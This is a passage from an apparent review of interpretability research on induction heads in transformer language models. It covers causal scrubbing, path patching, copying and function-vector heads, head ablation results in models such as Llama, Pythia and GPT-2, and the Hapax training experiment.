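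*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) extends substitution to all of a model's heads, using short programs that predict where each head attends. The best programs' predictions overlapped almost perfectly with the real patterns, but for a substantial fraction of heads the overlap was below 60%. Replacing up to 30–40% of all heads with their best-fitting programs did not reduce the model's ability to answer questions. This result is the strongest evidence for the programs in cases where removing the same heads would have done harm, because models can often lose some heads with little effect.

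Substituting the pattern bypasses the head's QK circuit, so it tests whether attending to the right place is enough, but not whether the model finds that place the way Elhage and colleagues described.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing that second claim. Any hypothesis about a circuit implies that some parts of the model's computation are irrelevant to the behavior. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing those parts with their values from other texts should not change the loss.

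The method replaces a part's value with one from another text. Any text will do if the part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, but if the part is supposed to represent some feature, the other text must have the same feature. For example, if a head's output records only that the previous token was "urs", its output after "urs" in any other text should work equally well.

Redwood Research prefers this to zero or mean ablation because the claim under test is that a part carries no relevant information, not that the model would work equally well without it. Suppose a head's output is always either +1 or −1. Its mean is 0, a value that later layers never normally receive and may handle badly. A value from another text is always one they normally receive, but it carries no information about the current text.

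A first-layer head can affect an induction head's queries, keys and values, so the method treats each path through the model as if it had its own copy of the input. Researchers can then scramble the earlier head's contribution to the keys, for instance, while leaving its contribution to the values intact.

### Testing the simple story

The Redwood researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They chose which heads to study by looking at attention patterns. Two second-layer heads showed the induction pattern on a short text about the Dursleys, and one first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token on a short piece of web text.

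They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens for which induction usually predicts better than simple statistics about which token follows which. They selected these positions by the current token, without looking at the next one, so the data also included cases where induction predicts the wrong token.

The loss on these tokens was 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on a different text and left the rest of the model alone, it rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the effect they wanted to explain. A hypothesis that recovers 51% of it, for example, lowers the loss to 0.186.

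The simple story of the induction circuit makes a claim about each of the induction head's three inputs:

- **Queries** depend only on the embedding of the current token. Scrambling everything else that reaches the queries left 51% of the effect.
- **Keys** depend only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back. This recovered 79%, even though the researchers also took that head's attention weights from another text.
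- **Values** depend only on the embedding of the attended token. This recovered 90%.

With all three restrictions in place, the model recovered only 35%. When the Redwood researchers described the experiment to some of Olsson's coauthors, who knew the circuit well, and asked them to guess the figure, their guesses were roughly right.

### What the refinements added

The Redwood researchers then relaxed the hypothesis step by step. The table gives the share of the effect that each version recovered.

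| Version of the hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include all first-layer heads, with attention weights from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Also let queries and keys use four first-layer heads without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
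| 4. As version 2, but for queries, assume three of those heads attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As version 4, but allow for exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first change helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, and so add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads evidently learned to use this copy as well as the original embedding, but the test of the simple story had scrambled the copy.

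The second change allows for matches on more than one token. Three tokens was the shortest window that captured nearly all of this effect.

The third change deals with heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one text, such a head attended to all the occurrences of "Democratic". In the first layer, every copy has the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current position. Attention weights from another text would point to the wrong positions and change that output. Running these heads normally solved the problem, but it also preserved any other effects they have.

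Version 4 replaces this freedom with the specific claim that the three heads might as well attend only to the current token. It recovers slightly less, 86% instead of 91%, but is a better explanation because it rules out more. A hypothesis that every part of the model matters would recover 100% without explaining anything.

The last version accounts for the fact that the previous-token head does not always attend one position back. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it often attends two positions back. The researchers used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, then took attention weights only from positions of the same type. This raised the total to 89%.

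In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three. For the simple story, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Each simplification seems to weaken the induction heads by its own factor, so combining several moderately good approximations can produce a poor one.

### How much is 35%?

It is hard to tell how wrong an explanation is when it recovers only 35%. The percentages compare average losses, do not measure fractions of a mechanism, and can exceed 100% or fall below zero. One of the method's creators later wrote of being "pretty confused" about what the percentages mean, and was unsure whether such explanations are basically wrong or mostly right with minor factors missing. A commenter on *Causal Scrubbing* worried that the method sets too high a bar for calling something a circuit.

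The method can also fail to reject a wrong or incomplete hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which of them a head detects. A hypothesis may also appear to work well because it leaves out parts of the model that normally suppress a behavior.

A lower loss on one token can also offset a higher loss on another. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) therefore used a stricter measure, the average absolute change in loss per token, on what appears to be the same model. They also measured the loss on all tokens, not only those where induction tends to help.

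On this measure, the simple hypothesis explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. When each input was tested separately, it explained 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys and 64.1% for values. Adding what the first-layer heads write about the current and previous tokens raised the total to 48.6%, and allowing three-token matches raised it to 55.2%.

A newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste shows why the choice of measure matters. It mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. Restricting the induction heads to the simpler mechanism weakens that prediction and so reduces the loss on "Jazz". In an average over many tokens, this lower loss counts in favor of the hypothesis, although it is another case where the simplified model behaves differently from the intact one.

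Using the same article, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that one of the two induction heads has a second behavior, which they call parroting. The head attends to some earlier words, such as distinctive names, because words of that kind tend to recur, and it makes the model more likely to predict them whether or not the current token matches an earlier one. Including the paths needed for parroting brought the total to 73.5%.

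Without those paths, the hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, compared with 46% on less common tokens that had merely appeared before. A prefix-matching score would miss the second behavior because it counts only attention to the induction target. The behavior did show up in the head's attention on ordinary text, where the head repeatedly attended to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC".

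The losses in the two studies don't seem to be on the same scale. On the same selection of tokens, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report an average absolute change of 0.907 when they scramble the induction heads. This is more than 0.160 and 0.213 combined, which is impossible if all three are ordinary losses per token. The earlier analysis may have averaged over every position, counting the unselected ones as zero. This would not affect the percentages, because they are ratios.

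In both studies, researchers chose heads by looking at their attention patterns, and scrambling those heads clearly damaged the model's predictions. The patterns were therefore a good guide to which heads perform induction, but a poorer guide to how those heads find their targets. Most of what the simple explanation missed was extra information reaching the queries and keys, and attention weights show only the result of comparing the two.

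### Starting from the causal effect

In the work on small models, researchers found heads by their attention patterns and then intervened on them. This can show that heads with the pattern matter, but it may miss heads that do something similar with a different pattern. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues first used activation patching to find heads that help models copy, then examined where those heads attend.

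Their token copying score works as follows:

1. Build a prompt from a sequence of random tokens, a line break and the start of the same sequence again.
2. Make a second version with different tokens before the line break, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Save one head's output at the last token of the first prompt and insert it at the same position in the second.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the token that should come next.
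5. Average the increase over many prompts.

The concept copying score is used to find heads that copy a whole word or name at once. The researchers put a multi-token item in the sequence, such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The second half of the prompt ends with "w". They insert the head's output one position before this "w" and measure the change in the probability of "ax" after it. A head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax".

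As a check, they also measured how much heads raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. The largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words and names, so the concept heads were probably not just copying several tokens at a time.

These effects are tiny for individual heads. In Llama-2-7b, the highest concept copying score was 0.0011, an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next highest was roughly ten times smaller. Scores this small can still rank heads correctly, but it is then important to check what happens when a whole group of heads is removed.

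### Where the copying heads attend

Neither copying score uses attention weights, so comparing the scores with attention is a fair test of whether the attention pattern accompanies the causal effect. Feucht and colleagues measured attention to the next token, as in the prefix-matching score, and separately to the last token of a multi-token word or name. They weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, following Kobayashi and colleagues.

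The heads with the highest token copying scores mostly attended to the next token, while the top concept heads mostly attended to the last token of the next word. For instance, when Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, which makes that token a sensible place to copy the meaning from.

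Across all the heads in Llama-2-7b, the token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token. In statistical terms, attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in the first score and 19% in the second. The correlations were also significant in Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, although the researchers describe the data as noisy. A head's pattern is useful evidence about what it copies, but many individual heads do not fit the trend.

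Some heads fit the descriptions of both token copying heads and concept heads. The head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the best concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that concept heads may develop from token copying heads. This was less clear in Pythia.

### Removing each kind of copying head

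To test what each group does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words followed by a second list to complete. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies. In another task, the models had to copy random tokens. The researchers then replaced the output of each of the highest-ranked heads with that head's average output over ordinary text.

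The table summarizes the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without top token heads | Without top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalizing English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

The model can copy English words by either route, so it could still copy them when one group of heads was missing. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the concept heads again harmed the tasks that depend on meaning most, but the effects of removing the token heads were less clear.

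The concept score uses only multi-token words, so word length could have caused part of the contrast. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with single-token words. Removing concept heads still hurt translation more than it hurt exact copying, but the gap was smaller.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. It kept most of the meaning but dropped a phrase and changed others. Llama-3-8b, when copying a short Python program, replaced a loop with an equivalent one-line expression. This is strong evidence that the heads separate exact wording from meaning, because a model that had simply lost its ability to copy would be unlikely to produce a correct alternative.

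A search based only on prefix matching would have missed most of the concept heads, even though they are important for translation. The causal search found them first, and their attention patterns then helped explain what they did. For the token heads, starting with attention patterns or with causal tests led to much the same description.

### Reading attention on heads already tested

In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) read the attention patterns of heads that Feucht and colleagues had already tested. They wanted to explain why an apparently redundant sentence can sound natural. "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" mentions France twice. The repetition makes sense if an earlier sentence has said that Mary will join one of two programs: philosophy, which would take her to France or Spain, or mathematics, which would take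 her to Germany or France.

Given a context of this kind, 72.3% of people completed the second sentence with the repeated item, compared with 28.2% after a plain list in which one item also appeared twice. Most of the language models showed the same contrast, although the smallest did so less reliably.

The researchers then examined the nine heads in Llama-2-7b with the largest causal effects on copying. After the structured context, these heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the first sentence, but after the plain list they did not. When the first sentence ended with "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France", the heads attended much less strongly to the repeated word, and the models were less likely to repeat it.

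This last result suggests that the heads were matching the wording. The sentence to complete ends with "Germany or", and the best match is an earlier "Germany or" followed by "France". A head that matched only "or" would have several equally good targets, so the heads probably used at least two tokens, as in Redwood's tests. The plain list is also a weak control for the heads, because it contains no "or" and so gives an induction head little to match, whatever information the model had extracted about the two programs.

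In a separate patching experiment, Boguraev and colleagues showed that the models store the context at each occurrence of the repeated word. They used a sentence that linked the first mention of "France" to physics and the second to math. Inserting the activations from the first mention into a later, ambiguous one made "physics" a more likely continuation, while inserting those from the second made "math" more likely.

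That experiment did not change the attention of the nine heads, so it cannot show that the stored context affects what they copy. The earlier patching makes it reasonable to read their attention as a sign of copying. But it established their role on a different task, and they might contribute less when a model completes sentences about France.

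## Ablation in large language models

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two abilities that need separate tests in large models. One is copying a name, phrase or list from earlier in the prompt. The other is learning a task from examples, usually called few-shot learning. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to work out that the task is to name capitals and then supply "Cairo", which is not in the prompt.

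Several later studies use a collection of tasks from Todd and colleagues, who call a task extractive if the answer appears in the prompt and abstractive if it doesn't. Classification falls in between. To label a film review "positive", a model has to judge the review, but it can copy the word from an earlier example.

### Early evidence from OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied Meta's OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads in 64 layers. They wanted to know how many of these heads the model needs for 14 tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning. Ablating every head separately would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

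importance(h) = average of |a_h · ∂L/∂a_h|

Here a_h is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. The dot product estimates how much the loss would change if the output were set to zero. It uses a linear approximation of the loss, so it can be wrong for heads with large effects.

Bansal and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

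To see where induction heads fell in this order of importance, the researchers tracked how much of the heads' total prefix-matching score remained as heads were removed. Most of it remained after the least important 20% of heads were removed, and it fell steeply only after 40%. The total copying score declined steadily from the start. Heads that match prefixes therefore tend to be among the more important ones, while even unimportant heads often copy. Heads that mattered when the prompt included examples also generally had higher prefix-matching scores than those that mattered without examples.

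This is evidence that two rankings overlap. The researchers never removed the top prefix-matching heads as a group, so they could not say how much the tasks depended on those heads.

### Removing the heads with the highest scores

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. The top 1% is about 10 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. They used mean ablation, averaging over 500 texts of 3,000 tokens. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, because heads in some layers may matter more than heads in others, regardless of their function.

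Their main tasks used arbitrary labels, so the models had to learn the labels from the prompt. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random sequences such as "Z E W F" had the label "Bar". The recursion task used sequences like "V D D D". Other tasks used pairs of words. In one, a fruit paired with an animal had the label "Foo", and a piece of furniture paired with a profession had the label "Bar".

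The table gives the accuracy in percent. The models saw 10 examples in the tasks with two labels and 20 in those with four.

| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
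| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points, which the paper's abstract rounds to "~32%". Removing 3% lowered it by up to 39.8 points and left accuracy on the letter tasks close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random heads from the same layers had much less effect, so the prefix-matching score had picked out heads that were unusually important for these tasks.

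The only possible answers were the labels, so the correct answer nearly always appeared in the examples. An induction head could help by attending from the final colon to the labels that followed earlier colons. In a word-pair prompt that Crosbie and Shutova examined, Llama's highest-scoring head attended from the final colon mostly to labels, especially the correct one. At the end of "grape", it attended to words that had followed other fruits. Like the pattern-matching head that Olsson and colleagues described, it seemed to match categories as well as exact tokens, although not all the top heads did this consistently.

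The experiment that blocked only the induction pattern gives some support to this explanation. In the word-pair tasks, the researchers stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier members of its own category. In the letter tasks, they applied this rule only to labels, colons and line breaks. Either way, the selected heads could no longer attend from the final colon to any earlier label. This usually did about as much damage as removing the heads, but it would also have disrupted a head that used the labels for some other purpose. The result therefore shows that these heads need access to the labels, but is weaker evidence that they find them by prefix matching.

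In InternLM2, blocking usually did more harm than removal. With 3% of heads affected, accuracy on the repetition task was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. A blocked head still attends to other tokens, so it may add misleading information, while a head removed by mean ablation contributes only its average output.

### Accuracy can hide a preference for one label

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* repeated these tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with slightly different word pairs and reported the two labels separately. With ten examples in the prompt and the top 3% of heads removed, the model's recall on sequences that had a pattern (the share it correctly identified) fell by 75 to 77 percentage points in the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 in the word tasks.

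In the repetition task, recall fell by 76.7 points on the patterned sequences but rose by 14.5 points on those without a pattern. The two groups were the same size, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points, which is broadly in line with what Crosbie and Shutova found. The damaged model had mostly stopped answering "Foo", the label for patterned sequences, rather than guessing at random between the two labels.

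This could mean that the heads detect patterns, as the paper argues. But some of the outputs were also broken, and a model that can no longer keep the labels straight might default to one of them. Accuracy on two labels cannot distinguish these possibilities very well.

### Ordinary language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also tested sentiment analysis, question answering and other classification tasks. Models can do many of these without examples, so the researchers measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. Suppose a model scores 80% with examples and 60% without. If ablation reduces these scores to 66% and 58%, the benefit falls from 20 points to 8, or by 60%.

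In Llama, on a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads reduced the benefit of examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On film reviews the reduction was 113%, so the ablated model did worse with ten examples than with none. For most tasks in both models, ablating the top heads hurt accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them, although hate-speech detection in Llama was an exception. This pattern makes it less likely that the ablation merely damaged the models in general.

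The researchers then replaced the normal labels with "Foo" and "Bar". Llama still performed better than chance on three of the tasks, and removing the top 1% of heads cut its performance by around 20% on each. Removing 3% did not reduce performance further, so the heads responsible were probably among the ten or so with the highest scores.

These results are the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning. But they come from tasks in which the model chooses between labels it has just seen, so they leave open whether the heads help it learn the task or only retrieve the label.

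### Copying lists

Bajaj and colleagues tested copying more directly, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They borrowed from psychology experiments in which people recall a list of words they have studied. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word at index 250. They measured the probability each model assigned to every word in the list as the next token, and averaged it over 5,000 random orders. Induction heads should favor the word that followed the repeated one in the list.

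The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B gave that word a probability of 0.043 with a single induction head removed. The probability was 0.014 with 100 induction heads removed and 0.069 with 100 random heads removed. Removing random heads increased the probability in most of the models, possibly because some of those heads normally reduce copying. In the base version of Gemma-2-9b, however, the probability fell from 0.071 to 0.002 without 100 induction heads and to 0.005 without 100 random ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about induction heads in particular.

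Llama-3.1-8B barely showed the effect in the first place. Its base version gave the next word a probability of about 0.001, less than the 0.002 it would get if the probability were spread evenly over the 500 words. One repeated word is weak evidence that a whole list is about to repeat, so a low probability doesn't mean the model cannot copy.

The second experiment gave the models an explicit copying task. Each prompt contained 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and ended with a list for the model to copy. Bajaj and colleagues measured how often the model followed a letter with the one that came next in the original list. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably, so the table covers only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

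| Model | Intact | Without 50 induction heads | Without 50 random heads | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

With 50 heads removed, the difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads is large in three of the four models. With 100 removed, random ablation also does severe damage, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen model it does more than removing induction heads. One hundred heads is about a tenth of Llama's attention heads, which is probably too many for a useful comparison. The random heads also came from anywhere outside the top 300 by prefix-matching score, whereas Crosbie and Shutova matched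 random heads to induction heads by layer.

Removing a single head can weaken copying in smaller models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the head with the highest prefix-matching score in each of eight small open models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this lowered a measure of copying by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Across the eight models, the correlation between the highest score and how much a model gained from context was not statistically significant (rank correlation 0.57, p = 0.139). The test could easily have missed a real relationship, because it included only eight models and all had top scores of at least 0.869.

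### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which might also explain few-shot learning. Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, had found that models represent the task shown in a prompt as a vector. If researchers extract this vector from prompts about antonyms and add it to the residual stream in a new context, the model produces antonyms there without any examples. Function-vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs make up the vector.

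To find them, Yin and Steinhardt used activation patching:

1. Run the model on prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples. "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing" might become "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens", so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
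4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
5. Average the increase over many prompts and tasks.

For example, if the probability of "Cairo" rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the head's score on that prompt is 0.04. Unlike the prefix-matching score, this score already measures causal effect.

As a check, the researchers added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads for each task and inserted the total into the model while it read shuffled prompts. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy seen with correct examples.

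The 12 models studied had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% by prefix-matching score, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads typically appeared in slightly later layers than induction heads. But the two scores were related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching.

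### Comparing the two kinds of head

This correlation makes ablation harder to interpret, because removing the top 10% of heads by prefix-matching score will probably remove many function-vector heads as well. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each test both by removing heads on score alone and by protecting the other group. In the protected version, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

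They tested the models on 19 tasks, removing between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation. Without protection, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With protection, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial harm. The gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds mattered about equally.

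The results differed for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, so a model that can copy them predicts later tokens better whether or not it can learn a new task from examples.

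The comparison between the two kinds of head is somewhat uneven because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They selected and tested function-vector heads on different tasks, but one would still expect the causal score to be the better predictor. The comparison with random heads is more informative. In the larger models, when the function-vector heads were left intact, ablating heads with high prefix-matching scores seemed to do almost no more damage than ablating random heads.

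Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations credited induction heads with the effects of heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads. This may explain part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, but probably not all of it. In the seven models where the top 2% of each group did not overlap, sparing one group while ablating the other cannot change which heads are removed at 1% or 2%. Llama-3-8B was not among the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt tested, so its overlap could be larger.

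The tasks could also explain much of the difference. Crosbie and Shutova's models had to choose between labels in the prompt, while many of the tasks in Todd and colleagues' collection require answers that the examples don't contain. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" tests with the function-vector heads protected would help separate the two explanations.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers", which promote the task's answer, and "cancellers", which work against it. In three Pythia models and two families of tasks, zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Heads that a score identifies as involved in a task therefore don't necessarily all help with it.

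### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads across eight training checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had earlier shown high prefix-matching scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

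One explanation is that heads first learn to match and copy, and some then build on this to represent tasks in a more general way. Another is that the heads continue to do induction alongside something else, which spreads out their attention and lowers their induction score.

Yin and Steinhardt favor the first explanation but point out that some function-vector heads never had high prefix-matching scores. Either way, a head's score at one checkpoint may not describe what it does later. Large models may also need induction heads to learn few-shot tasks, even if they no longer rely on them once trained. Removing heads from a finished model cannot test this.

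### Training a model to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that possibility by changing how a model learns. Their method, Hapax, ignores the training loss on any token that an induction head could predict, meaning any token that followed the same predecessor earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", Hapax ignores the loss on the second "cat" because "The cat" has already appeared. The model still reads the word but isn't trained to predict it there.

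The researchers trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The Hapax method ignored 31.7% of those tokens. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy in repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly.

Training on fewer tokens was not enough to explain the Hapax model's low accuracy at repeating random sequences, which was 13.3% after 5,000 steps. At the same point, a model whose training ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model.

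Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the examples by chance. The researchers also ran a version that excluded any example whose answer matched the correct one.

| Tasks | Examples | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Usual | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 | Correct answer excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |
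| Three sentence-level tasks | Usual | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks | Correct answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

With the usual examples, the Hapax model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference between the two models was statistically significant. With the correct answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28 such tasks. The two models also began to learn the tasks at about the same point in training.

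The second comparison probably makes the Hapax model look better than it is. If every example in a sentiment task has the label "negative", predicting "negative" again is reasonable, so leaving the correct answer out of the examples penalizes a model for using the labels it sees. A model that copies less will make this mistake less often. The results with the usual examples are therefore a fairer guide. With those examples, the two models are about equal overall, though the Hapax model is much worse on the sentence-level tasks. Both models had low accuracy, which makes it harder to say how either result would extend to more capable models.

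The Hapax model still developed function-vector heads, and they mattered for abstractive tasks. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads made the correct token less likely when the model had to repeat a random sequence, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Attention to the correct token was therefore a poor indicator of copying in the Hapax model, whose training gave little incentive to copy.

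Some prefix matching may arise without any training for it. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with previous-token heads from the ordinary model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five for prefix matching in the fully trained model, so they may have started with a slight tendency to match prefixes.

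The experiment also helps explain the difference between Yin and Steinhardt's two measures. The gap between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens grew suddenly early in the ordinary model's training, but in the Hapax model the gap got worse. When the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden change disappeared from the ordinary model and the two models had similar results. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used to connect induction heads with in-context learning seems to depend mostly on copying, at least in models of this size.

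Hapax weakened induction without eliminating it, so the remaining heads could still have helped with abstractive tasks. The main comparison used one training run per model, although two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The experiment shows what a model can learn with little copying, which may differ from what an ordinary model does when copying is available.

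### Which causal claim the score supports

In models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores makes a model much worse at reproducing text from the prompt, including the labels in its examples. High scores are therefore evidence that these heads, as a group, contribute causally to copying. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they are the main mechanism for learning tasks from examples. For abstractive tasks, function-vector heads are a better candidate.

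How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was trained. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second started with few layers and added more during training by copying existing layers, including their induction heads. The third passed its input through the same block of layers several times.

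Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads also remained important. This comparison is the most recent, but its models are smaller than Llama-3-8B. InternLM2-20B is the largest model in which any of these studies removed heads chosen by prefix matching, so the evidence for larger models is still the overlap that Bansal and colleagues found in OPT-66B.

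## Why scores and ablation effects can disagree

In *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroing the GPT-2 small head with the highest prefix-matching score (0.935) made the model slightly better at copying. But when Wang (2026) removed the five highest-scoring heads together in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the same model lost 60.8% of what it gained from copying, so the single-head result does not show that GPT-2 small can do without its induction heads.

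### Several heads doing the same job

Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The "induction gain" is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small it is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats. Wang then replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages and measured how much of the gain disappeared.

Wang also removed larger groups of heads, chosen from the weights alone. To find them, Wang computed composition scores for every pair of heads in different layers, kept the unusually strong connections, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads included all five top induction heads.

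The table gives the share of the induction gain that each ablation removed. The last column is the median for five random sets of heads from outside the community.

| Model | Heads in the community | Without top five heads | Without whole community | Without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
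| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means that the second copy became harder to predict than the first.

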